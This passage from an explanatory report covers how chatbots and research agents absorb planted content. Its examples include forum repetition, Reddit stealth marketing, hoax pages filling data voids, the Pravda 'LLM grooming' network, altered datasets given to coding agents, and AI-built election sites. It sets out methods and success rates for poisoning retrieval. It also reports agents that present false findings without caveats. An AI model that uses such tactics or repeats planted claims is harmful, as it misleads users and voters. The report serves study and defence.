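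Finally, the researchers looked for signs of the attack in the finished reports. On average, an altered report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on different questions were to each other. The researchers concluded that this kind of check would not detect the attack. However, two reports on the same question should be more alike anyway, so a fairer comparison would have been between two clean reports on the same question. Even so, a general measure of similarity seems unlikely to reveal a single added recommendation, because the addition changes so little of the report.

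### Source type against repetition

An agent could also protect itself by giving more weight to reliable sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether language models do this. They gave 13 open models two conflicting claims about a fictional person, product or event and asked which was correct. Each claim came from a made-up government agency, newspaper, named individual or social media user.

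The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and users with more followers. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most of the models still usually picked one of the two claims.

Repetition overturned this ranking. The researchers set a claim from a government agency against a claim from social media, and presented the social media claim in three ways:

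- Showing it twice, under the names of two different users, shifted the models' answers by an average of 34 percentage points, and all 13 models then favoured it.
- Showing it twice under the same user's name worked almost as well, with a shift of 30 points.
- Showing it once, under the names of both users, produced a shift of only 6 points, and the models kept to the government's claim.

The models therefore responded mainly to the number of copies of a claim and hardly at all to the number of people making it. This is a serious weakness on a subject that one forum dominates, since forums hold so many copies of the same advice. Someone promoting a product could get the same benefit by repeating a claim.

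Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small model, to answer as it would have if nothing had been repeated. This training, combined with an instruction to consider the sources, reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government claim competed with an unattributed one. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The reduction was similar (78.3%) when the competing claim came from social media, although the training examples had included neither governments nor social media users.

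The experiment was deliberately artificial. It presented two equally plausible claims in tables, and the models had to choose an answer without reasoning. A current agent that reasons about its sources might do better, but preferring official sources helps only if one of them addresses the question. Health agencies have probably not published a page about every compound discussed on r/Peptides, and a planted sentence that nothing contradicts may work without being repeated. In the Cornell Tech simulation, adding one sentence to one page often worked.

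### Reddit's countermeasures and r/poison

Reddit has commercial reasons to remove planted posts, since OpenAI and Google pay to use its content. *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in Deccan Chronicle, describes covert marketing aimed at chatbots as a new kind of spam for the company. Reddit relies heavily on its users to remove content that breaks the rules, but also uses language models to look for coordinated fake activity.

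A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day, have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments, and have cut users' exposure to spam by 20% (*Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems*, 2026). MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) adds that Reddit removes nearly two million fake votes a day. These are Reddit's own figures, and they describe what it caught. The risk to chatbots depends on how many planted posts stay up long enough for a search engine to list them, which neither Reddit's figures nor the Cornell Tech study measured.

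Reddit asks accounts to prove that a person runs them only when it already suspects a bot, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). Novaknown also estimates that about 40 cents' worth of bought votes could make a post popular enough for chatbots to quote, assuming Reddit doesn't remove the votes. Even if Reddit removed most of them, the cost would still be trivial for a company selling peptides.

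Some people plant false text on Reddit without selling anything, and some do it openly. AdNews describes r/poison, a group that opposes the use of people's posts for AI and had 46,000 followers by August 2026, seven months after it began. Its members falsely posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026, after a bite from the vice president. For a time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary included this claim when people asked whether Trump was dead.

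Trump is one of the most written-about people in the world, so a shortage of text about him can't explain the mistake. But few pages discuss whether he has died of rabies, and the posts answered that question directly. In that respect the story is like an invented subject, which no earlier text covers.

Reddit took no action against the group, which a company spokesperson called r/poisonai, because the posts were clearly satire. People reading the whole post would probably agree, since it gave the vice president's age as 205, but DuckDuckGo's summary repeated the date and cause of death without the jokes. A rule that works for people who read the original post can therefore leave up text that misleads those who see only a chatbot's summary.

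### How quickly the sources can change

Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations fell by 86% in August 2026, according to the analytics company Promptwatch. The share averaged 3.83% from 18 July to 7 August, but only 0.52% from 14 to 17 August, as reported in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Over the same period, Reddit citations fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in its AI Mode. Promptwatch warned that a fault in its data collection could have affected the size of the drop.

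The cause is uncertain. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* describes two separate falls. On 8 August, Reddit's share dropped from nearly 4% to about 2.5%, and the proportion of ChatGPT's background searches limited to a single website jumped from 0.37% to 16.8%. That jump could explain the first fall, but the larger one came six days later, when the proportion was stable. Willison (2026) looked for a change in ChatGPT's hidden instructions that would discourage it from using Reddit and could not find one.

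Something similar had happened in September 2025, when Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations fell from roughly 10% to 2%, according to *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026). One explanation was that Google had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at a time, which made it harder to find threads lower in the rankings. Reddit was again the site ChatGPT cited most in the first half of 2026, according to data reported by the marketing agency Foundation Inc. Percentages from different analytics companies aren't directly comparable. Promptwatch, for example, put Reddit's share at only 3.2% in September 2025.

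Klonick and DiResta point out that users had almost no way to know about either change. The same uncertainty applies to other sources. Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reports that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by up to 90% while their Google rankings remained stable. A study of which communities an assistant relies on may therefore be out of date within a week, and a company's investment in planted posts may lose its value just as quickly.

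A change in search doesn't affect what the model learned from Reddit during training. *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model* describes an analysis of ChatGPT's network traffic. Brands that ChatGPT included in its first search query appeared in 68.9% of the final answers, compared with 2.1% for brands that came up only in the search results. This suggests that the model often starts with products from its training data, although the search results probably mention many brands that no sensible answer would include. The analysis can't show whether the model learned about those products from Reddit.

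The average share also hides large differences between questions. *ChatGPT searched one subreddit by name* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a search for live chat software in which ChatGPT fetched 84 Reddit pages and cited none of them. Four days later, on the same account, ChatGPT chose to search r/whatnotapp, a subreddit about a shopping app, for posts from the past ten years. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) reports that six of the eight citations in that answer went to that subreddit. Even if the other two came from separate websites, the effective number of sources was only about 1.7.

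## Invented subjects that only one page describes

The effective number of sources on a subject can't fall below one, and inventing the subject is the easiest way to reach that minimum. If someone makes up a contest or a disease and publishes a page about it, a chatbot that searches for it can find only that page. The page doesn't have to compete with other text on the subject, as a sentence planted on a busy forum would. These cases are convenient for research because the researchers know that the claim is false and who wrote it.

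### Data voids

Search engines had this problem before chatbots did. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) call a search term a "data void" when the available material is scarce, missing or deeply problematic. Michael Golebiewski worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, and danah boyd was a researcher at Microsoft and the research institute Data & Society. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that in 2016 the two noticed people on forums planning to capture search terms that hardly anyone used. Golebiewski came up with the name, but Google preferred "information gap" to avoid using a Microsoft employee's term.

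One of their examples was Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. A search for it returned mostly pages from weather, property and directory sites that automatically create a page for every town. Bing received hardly any searches for the name in February 2018. A stranger could have got a new website onto the first page of results with a little search optimisation, and people went on to the second page in fewer than 3% of Bing searches.

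Many people can also rush to fill a void overnight. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, another small place in Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. People on Twitter and Reddit quickly tied its name to the left-wing movement Antifa, and within hours Newsweek ran a headline attributing to far-right media the claim that Antifa was responsible. Search results cut off the attribution, so readers saw only the claim.

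Golebiewski and boyd argue that someone has to publish good pages, because if bad pages are only removed, new ones can take their place. This is harder for an invented subject, since nobody writes an article to explain that an unknown contest never took place.

### A hot-dog championship in South Dakota

In February 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for a personal website, "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". The article ranked Germain first and cited a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Germain's account that within 24 hours ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews in Google Search were repeating the ranking, though Claude was not. Some answers mentioned that the article might be a joke, but after Germain added the words "this is not satire", the chatbots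 seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

Despite Schneier's title, the false article almost certainly reached the chatbots through retrieval, since they were repeating it within a day. The article also had little competition. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed a flat line for searches on the subject.

Germain wrote a second article, about invented traffic police who are good at hula-hooping. The host of Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* typed in a question about them during the interview, and Google's AI described two of the officers.

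These demonstrations show that the trick can work with one ordinary website and very little effort, but not how often it works. Google's AI repeated the claim in both of Germain's tests, but with only two attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 16% to 100%. People are also more likely to publish an attempt that worked. The tests also don't explain why Claude behaved differently. It may have treated the article as unreliable, or its search may not have found the article.

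In one known failed attempt, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article claiming victory at a later contest in Paris, but a chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain attributes this to several other pages that had mentioned the South Dakota contest by then, including the BBC's own article, which repeated the claim to say it was false. Coverage of the hoax helped in at least one case, since a reader of Schneier's blog posted an answer in which the chatbot Grok called the article deliberately fake.

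### An eye condition with one team behind it

A team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called "bixonimania", an eyelid condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) published in early 2024. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the papers stated that all of it was made up.

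In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called the invented disease bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. The four documents about it were on two websites and came from one author, so the effective number of sources is two by website and one by author.

Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show students how text passes from Common Crawl into a language model. But chatbots first answered questions about the invented disease within weeks of the first blog post, so they probably found the documents by searching the web. Asking the same questions with web search turned off would have helped to show whether the chatbots had searched for the disease or learned about it in pretraining. Models trained later could also have learned about it in pretraining.

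Whether chatbots named bixonimania depended heavily on how the question was worded. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes giving chatbots only the symptoms. They first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and reached bixonimania only after the conversation had ruled out other causes and turned to screen time. Doctors have written a great deal about sore eyelids, but only one team had written about bixonimania. As with the supplement questions, there can be a void for one question about a subject but not for another.

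Later, a peer-reviewed article cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. The journal retracted the article in March 2026. Until then, the article would have looked like independent support to anyone counting publications, but its only evidence for the disease was the hoax.

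### Fifty-six constructed voids

To find out how often such pages succeed, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi created 56 voids and put one page in each (*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, 2026). They first drafted 90 false but harmless claims about business, health, law, politics and technology. They kept a claim only if ChatGPT searched the web and found little or nothing about it. If a claim was about a renamed idea, the search could still return material on the original idea. ChatGPT then wrote an article of 700 to 1,000 words for each remaining claim, with invented names and details that the researchers could look for in answers.

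The researchers put 20 pages on a site more than six years old that Google already indexed, 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google, and 15 on new sites that they left for search engines to discover. Twenty-five days after publication, they asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 answers.

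The planted page appeared in 156 answers, or 31.0%. Of these, 144 cited the page, five used the invented details without a citation, and seven only listed the page as a source. The website's age and indexing mattered most.

| Product | Old site | New site, submitted to Google | New site, not submitted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini | 78.3% | 14.3% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38.3% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 51.7% | 30.2% | 0% |
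| All three | 56.1% | 29.1% | 0% |

The zeros probably occurred because the searches never found those pages, so the zeros don't measure how well the models judge a source. Without them, the overall rate rises to 42.3%.

Guerra and colleagues found no significant difference between the three products overall, but Gemini's results depended heavily on the website. It was by far the easiest to influence from the old site and the hardest from the new ones. An attacker with a cheap new website would have had much more success targeting ChatGPT.

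The results also varied by type of claim. The next table gives approximate rates for the five types, calculated from the results for individual claims. The rates include the pages that no search found.

| Type of void | Example | Answers with the planted page |
|---|---|---:|
| Claim about a recent event | Small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red | 49% |
| Invented term | "Mandate skew index", for the gap between votes and power | 33% |
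| Old term with a new meaning | "Heart balm actions", once lawsuits over emotional harm | 29% |
| New name for a familiar idea | "Dual proof login shielding", for two-factor authentication | 27% |
| Conspiracy theory | Governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside | 19% |

Claims about recent events still did best, and conspiracy theories worst, after the researchers allowed for the type of website. The researchers suggest that search engines favour new pages about current events and that loaded questions may make the models more cautious, but they didn't test either explanation.

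### Appearing in an answer and being believed

An answer can use a page and still warn against it, so Guerra and colleagues checked the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page for caveats. Forty of them had one, such as a note that no other source confirmed the claim. The other 109, or 21.6% of all 504 answers, gave no warning. That percentage is a better estimate than 31% of how often a chatbot presented the false material as reliable.

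Sceptical questions reduced how often the planted page appeared without a warning by more than the study's main results suggest. The page appeared in 28.0% of answers to sceptical questions and 31.0% of answers to neutral ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But when it did appear, 41% of answers to sceptical questions included a warning, compared with 16% of answers to neutral ones. Overall, the page appeared without a warning in 15.5% of answers to sceptical questions and 25.0% of answers to neutral ones. The researchers did not test this last difference for statistical significance.

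The planted page appeared more often when questions repeated more of the attacker's vocabulary, reaching 38.7% of answers when the researchers added two phrases from the page to each neutral question. Someone who has just read a persuasive post and copies its wording into a chatbot is therefore more likely to get the same claims back.

The style of the page had no detectable effect. In a separate test with difficult but ordinary search questions, accurate technical terms and statistics were each associated with about twice the odds that ChatGPT would retrieve a page. In the voids, pages with these and three similar features did no better than pages without them. Good presentation may help a page when there are others to choose from, and here there were hardly any competing pages. However, only ten of the 56 pages lacked the features, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

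Being the only page on a subject did not guarantee that a page would appear in answers. A page claiming that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding appeared in all nine answers about the jackets, while the page about 5G towers, on the same website, an old one, appeared in none. The type of void, the website and the other factors in the study left much of this variation unexplained.

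The experiment also had no comparison group. Guerra and colleagues did not plant pages on subjects that already had plenty of reliable coverage, partly because false claims about a subject like vaccines could do harm. Their results show that data voids are vulnerable, but not that they are more vulnerable than other subjects.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

A long argument about Russian propaganda depends on the same missing comparison. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a warning from the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers. This tactic, called LLM grooming, is meant to flood the web with so many copies of a claim that models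 absorb it in training or find it when they search.

Lawfare reports that in March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested the ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got much lower figures and proposed a different cause. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each eight times per chatbot, four from Manchester and four from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers cited a Pravda site to support a false claim.

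The citations depended on how obscure the question was:

- Three questions were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. None of the 96 answers cited a Pravda site.
- Five came from NewsGuard's report, such as whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social. Fourteen of 160 answers (9%) cited one.
- Five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as one about 13 Pentagon-supervised weapons laboratories in Armenia. Twenty of 160 answers (12.5%) cited one.

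Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots use Pravda sites when they can find little else. Their best evidence is that chatbots didn't cite the sites at all for well-known claims, where reliable coverage was available. The network presumably has plenty of articles about these claims too, such as those about NATO in Ukraine, because it republishes state media in bulk. But this result rests on three questions, and the researchers classified questions by judgement instead of counting the reliable pages for each.

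The gap between 33% and 5% is partly due to different methods. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to call it disinformation. Their own average, however, conceals a large problem with Copilot, which supplied 28 of the 34 Pravda citations and cited the network in 35% of its answers to the ten narrower questions. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it.

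Citations also can't be used to test the part of the grooming theory about training. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, without citing any Pravda site. It might have learned those claims from its training data, found them on other websites or guessed. The researchers consider guessing less likely, because different chatbots made the same mistakes, but could not rule it out.

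Ridl, a website of commentary on Russia, argues that the two sets of findings are compatible, which seems right. Publishing huge numbers of automatically translated articles will fill many voids, whether or not anyone targeted them. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure stories, whereas Pravda copies everything. That is a good argument about the network's intentions, but those intentions don't change the answer given to a reader who asks about the Armenian laboratories.

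The right remedy depends on why chatbots cite the network. If they do so only when nothing better exists, reliable articles on neglected stories should reduce the problem. Those articles would help much less if the network's volume of text also gets it cited when good coverage exists.

### Research agents with genuine data available

A July 2026 experiment suggests that good sources don't always provide protection. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested AI agents that find a dataset online, analyse it and write up the results. For each of five topics, they made versions of a genuine dataset that reversed or exaggerated its conclusion. They added a misleading description and stored the altered data privately on sites such as GitHub and Kaggle, but made it look public to the agents.

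In 450 runs of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the prompts never mentioned a dataset, but the agents retrieved the altered data 84% of the time. They flagged the manipulation in only 6% of runs. In 49.6% of runs, the final report contained the false findings with no caveat. That rate was lowest for Codex, at 31.3%, compared with 55.3% for Claude Code and 62.0% for Gemini CLI.

Success ranged from 35.6% on the safety of self-driving cars to 68.9% on whether using AI reduces people's motivation. All five topics had a genuine dataset, so the availability of one can't explain this range. Gyevnár and colleagues point instead to the wording of the prompts and to what the agents already believed about each topic. Sometimes an agent found both versions, criticised the methods behind the genuine data and accepted the altered copy.

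This is evidence that data voids aren't the whole explanation, but it doesn't contradict the results for well-known claims about Ukraine. A chatbot answering a news question can compare many articles that agree with each other, but an agent that needs numbers to analyse may choose a single dataset, and other sources then have little influence on the result.

The researchers also tried a defence in which the agent checks where a dataset came from before using it. The checks included looking for papers that refer to the dataset, comparing it with related datasets and searching for statistical oddities. With this defence, agents never ended a run by stating the false findings without a caveat, although they still used the altered data in 40% of runs. Disagreement with other datasets and simple anomalies, such as impossible values, best predicted whether an agent would rate the data as high-risk.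 On a subject with only one dataset, the agent would have nothing to compare it with and would have to rely on the forger making a careless mistake.

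## Local election questions answered from three small websites

A real subject can have almost as little text written about it as an invented one if the question is narrow enough. Thousands of publishers covered the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, but far fewer listed everything on the ballot at one rural address and explained each candidate's positions. Schaul and Duncan's Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026) cites a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information.

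### The Washington Post's test

In *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, Duncan and Schaul (2026) describe how the Post tested chatbots on election questions. The newspaper worked with Promptwatch, the analytics company that tracked Reddit's citations, and used one address in each of about 3,100 US counties. It asked chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity to make a voter guide for each address, with every race and what the candidates say about the biggest issues.

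A website called the Ballot Brief was the top source for both ChatGPT, which cited it in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot, which cited it in 75%. The chatbots also regularly cited two similar sites, DecodeTheVote and Smarter.Vote. The founders of all three told the Post that they depend almost entirely on AI to gather and summarise information. Ben Torres Ezrick, who runs the Ballot Brief, sends AI agents across the web to compile profiles of thousands of candidates. DecodeTheVote has AI characters describe candidates' records, and Smarter.Vote also tries to forecast results.

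A site that appears in 75% of answers doesn't necessarily supply 75% of the information. *Scoring With the Engine* reports an average of 4.5 citations per answer for Copilot and 17.8 for ChatGPT. If voter guides had the same averages, and 75% of them cited the Ballot Brief once, the site would account for about 17% of Copilot's citations and 4% of ChatGPT's. It could still be the only source for what an answer says about a particular candidate.

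The founders' figures are much larger. Ezrick counted more than 680,000 references by Microsoft's AI systems in 30 days, and Jacob Loukota of Smarter.Vote counted 1.7 million citations by AI bots, far outnumbering the site's human visitors. Neither figure measures how many people read the answers.

The test gave every county equal weight, so an address in a county with a few hundred residents counted as much as one in Los Angeles County. The results therefore represent places better than they represent voters, and probably give extra weight to areas with little local news. The number of answers per chatbot is also uncertain. Six chatbots answering for every county would have produced about 18,600 guides, but Schaul and Duncan refer to an analysis of "more than 3,000", so the Post may have divided the counties among the chatbots or checked only some of the guides. Even with 500 answers per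 chatbot, the margin of error on ChatGPT's 22% would be only about four percentage points.

### Mistakes that came from a website

The Ballot Brief credited Senator Jon Husted of Ohio with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot made the same mistake in an answer to the Post. Copilot is unlikely to have made such an unusual mistake independently, although both could have taken it from another page.

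The Post also found that the site had merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile and given several House members the wrong committee jobs. Some profiles of members of Congress lacked voting records and wrongly stated that the politician didn't seem to have a campaign website. An AI agent can easily make mistakes like these if it matches people by name or treats a failed search as proof that something doesn't exist.

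A clearer case comes from Burke County, Georgia, where ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district and cited myvotega.com, which had the same error. The site labels much of its content as AI-generated. Its owner, Kevin Cronin, was surprised that ChatGPT had used what he described to the Post as "a small beta site", and he corrected the page. Unlike Ezrick, who had hoped from the start that chatbots would use the Ballot Brief, Cronin apparently wasn't trying to reach them.

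These sites also may not be independent, since their agents may collect information from the same public pages. An AI-built site could copy an error from another such site or from a chatbot's answer. Experts told the Post that they feared this kind of feedback loop. The Husted and Burke County cases are evidence that errors can pass from a website to a chatbot, but the Post didn't trace an error from a chatbot back to a website.

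AI-generated sources are common on other subjects too. Mowafak Allaham, a doctoral researcher at Northwestern University, found that AI had produced 16% of the sources that chatbots cited on questions about politics, health and the environment.

### Mistakes the chatbots probably made themselves

To find the district for an address, a program has to locate the address on a map and compare it with the district boundaries. Official lookup tools do this when someone enters an address, but search engines usually can't find the result. A chatbot without access to such a tool may have to guess from the name of the town or county, which fails when a county contains parts of several districts.

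In Schaul and Duncan's analysis, 48% of the guides didn't include the district for the address. Of those that did, 22% had the wrong one, so about 41% of all the guides had the right district and 11% had the wrong one. Omitting the district leaves a guide incomplete, while including the wrong one can direct people to candidates they can't vote for.

Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ each gave a wrong district for more than one in five addresses. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity gave the fewest wrong districts, but only because they usually didn't name one. Ranking the chatbots by wrong answers alone would favor those that often didn't name a district.

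Some answers invented a race or put real people in the wrong one. ChatGPT listed a Senate election in Missouri, which had none in 2026, and Alexa listed Chuck Schumer's New York seat, which wasn't up for election. For a Wyoming address, Claude said it could confirm that Curt Meier and Ana Cordova were the Senate candidates. Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. Claude had probably found a real list of candidates and confused the offices. If so, a more reliable website would not have prevented the error.

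Google's AI Mode made two mistakes in an answer about Maryland. It put an address from the 4th district in the 5th, then wrote that Steny Hoyer, the 5th district's representative, faced an unnamed Republican. Hoyer had announced in January that he would retire, and the candidates were the Democrat Adrian Boafo and the Republican Chris Chaffee. The claim about Hoyer was out of date, so it could have come from the model's training or from an old web page.

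The Post attributes many of the errors to inaccurate websites, but it doesn't report how many came from sources and how many the chatbot made itself.

Most guides warned that they could be wrong or directed voters to a state website. The warnings were often at the bottom, below hundreds of words that looked reliable. Jevin West, who co-founded the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, told the Post that such warnings have limited effect.

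### Why small sites filled the gap

Chatbots rely less on small websites when the question is more general. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a September study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, analysed 2,400 answers from six models about voting in ten states. The models mostly used government sources for general questions about how to vote, which is reassuring because every state publishes that information.

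States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* found less consistent use of official sources. It describes 402 answers about voting in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, collected in January and February 2026. The researchers used a free ChatGPT account, Google AI in a private browsing session, and Google AI through an account with a history of visiting election-sceptic pages. According to the organisation's press release, *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*, ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in 39.4% of answers and Google AI in 55.6%. Wikipedia was the main source for answers about candidates, which were often incomplete.

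Wikipedia covers senators and governors well, but many candidates for county or school boards have no article. State websites usually list who is running without comparing their opinions. Local newspapers might compare them, but many places have little local coverage. The Post's request covered all of this, so a site with a profile of every candidate would match it closely. This is similar to a data void, although reliable information about most of the races did exist, scattered across different sources.

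Loukota thinks chatbots use Smarter.Vote because it cites its sources. That is possible, but nobody seems to have tested whether chatbots would use the site less if it removed its citations. Citations alone also don't make a summary accurate.

ChatGPT also couldn't use one established alternative, Ballotpedia, because the site had been blocking it. Ballotpedia is an online encyclopedia of US elections with a team of about 90 people. Two researchers who led analytics for Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign discovered the block while running their own tests. They also found that chatbots relied heavily on AI-generated sites for information about the midterms. Ballotpedia's chief executive, Leslie Graves, told the Post that faulty security settings had caused the block and that Ballotpedia had since removed it.

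Ballotpedia's block may help explain why ChatGPT used the Ballot Brief, but it doesn't explain why Copilot used it much more often, unless Ballotpedia was also blocking Microsoft. Better sources also don't guarantee correct answers. Amazon told the Post that Alexa is designed to use the Associated Press, Real Clear Politics and Ballotpedia instead of AI-generated databases, yet Alexa+ was one of the two chatbots that most often named the wrong district.

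### What changed in the second round

When the Post repeated its test after sharing the results with OpenAI, the share of ChatGPT answers that cited the Ballot Brief had fallen from 22% to 4%. OpenAI told the newspaper that it acts to improve answers when people report problems, so it may have changed how ChatGPT chooses election sources. But Ballotpedia removed its block the same week the Post contacted OpenAI. Either change could have caused the drop, and testing ChatGPT with Ballotpedia blocked again would help separate their effects.

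Claude moved in the opposite direction. It used established voter guides from non-profits in the first round but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second. Anthropic didn't explain why. A lack of alternatives is unlikely to be the reason, since the non-profit guides had been available to Claude a few weeks earlier. As with Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations, the sources changed quickly and without notice to users.

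Both companies also partnered with Democracy Works, a non-profit that supplies official voting information. ChatGPT and Claude added links to a trusted partner below many election answers. Voters can use these links to check an answer, but any errors in the answer remain.

Amazon identified the cause of Alexa's errors and paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides. Microsoft was looking into the results, and Google described systems that check AI Mode's claims against trusted data. Perplexity declined to comment. Ezrick told the Post that he tries to be accurate and doesn't want his site to be a voter's only source. He changed how the site works after seeing the newspaper's findings. The Post had partnerships with OpenAI and Perplexity, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the newspaper.

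The corrections came late. Mail ballots had gone out by 12 October, so some people may have voted before the second round of tests.

### Whether the answers had a political slant

*Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) focuses on who controls the Ballot Brief. Ezrick used to be an executive at Rumble, the video platform that provides the technology behind Donald Trump's Truth Social. He also held senior jobs at Google and Zoom.

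An owner's career is weak evidence about what a website contains. The Post described factual mistakes but didn't report that they favoured a party. "Dominated" is fair for Copilot but too strong for ChatGPT, which cited the site in fewer than a quarter of its answers even before the drop.

A site could still mislead voters without any deliberate slant. If its agents more often failed to find the voting records or campaign websites of one party's candidates, those candidates would look less experienced or less serious. Researchers could check for this by comparing how complete and accurate each party's profiles are in a random sample of races, and then test whether the same differences appear in chatbots' answers.

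Werdmuller's broader objection is that people are building reference sites to influence chatbots rather than to serve human readers, and it doesn't depend on Ezrick's politics. There is no sign that Ezrick planted false information, but someone else could use the same method to do so.

### Giving chatbots better voter guides

Some newsrooms publish careful local guides, but a chatbot may not find them. In October 2026 Hacks/Hackers, an organisation of journalists and technologists, launched the Voter Guide Commons to make such guides directly available to AI systems, each with its publisher's name and a link. Wisconsin Watch and Planet Detroit joined the pilot (*Hacks/Hackers Launches Voter Guide Commons to Feed Newsroom Guides Into AI Chatbots*, 2026). Participating publishers must do original, independent reporting and follow an ethics policy.

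Three weeks before the election, the project was looking for at least 50 publishers, including one in every state. One publisher per state would still leave most local races uncovered. Users also had to connect the commons to their chatbot, so it would not have helped people who typed in a question without doing that.

Another approach is to build an assistant around a trusted database. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. People who used an AI guide based on Ballotpedia data rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with people who used their preferred source of election information, they also reported a stronger intention to vote and chose candidates whose policies better matched their own preferences.

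Those ratings measure trust, and a voter who doesn't know the right district could trust a guide that gives the wrong one. For its next project, the Stanford team is working with the non-profit VoteMate on an assistant that starts from a voter's ballot and uses local election data from Democracy Works, so the model doesn't have to work out which races apply to an address. The assistant will still depend on someone having collected reliable information about the candidates.

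## What developers could audit

Chatbot companies could have noticed their assistants' reliance on the Ballot Brief before the Washington Post did, because they can see every page the assistants look up. They also have the training corpus, so they could check what a model's answers depend on when it doesn't search the web.

Such an audit could have seven steps. Researchers have tried versions of several of them, but no developer seems to have published an audit that combines them.

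| Step | Who could do it | Main cost | Has anyone reported doing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sort the corpus by subject | Developer, or anyone if the corpus is public | Computing | Yes, for broad subjects |
| 2. Count sources and near-copies | The same, and moderators within their own forum | Computing and some reading | Yes, for whole corpora and for mathematics |
| 3. Flag subjects with few effective sources | Developer, or anyone if the corpus is public | Very little after step 2 | Apparently not |
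| 4. Test answers where the forum and experts disagree | Anyone who can question the model | Experts' time | Unclear |
| 5. Retrain a small model without the main source, or estimate its influence | Developer, or a funded outsider with a public corpus | About $900 per training run | For sets of trivia facts, but apparently not for one forum |
| 6. Block the main source from retrieval and ask again | Developer, or an outsider with an open research agent | A few hundred answers | For eight large platforms at once |
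| 7. Check whether stated confidence falls when sources are few | Anyone who can question the model | A few hundred answers | Unclear |

Suppose the subject is the care of a rare pet lizard. Its keepers have one busy forum and a wiki that anyone can edit, and eight small websites also cover the animal. The developer's corpus has 2 billion documents.

### Finding the lizard's sources

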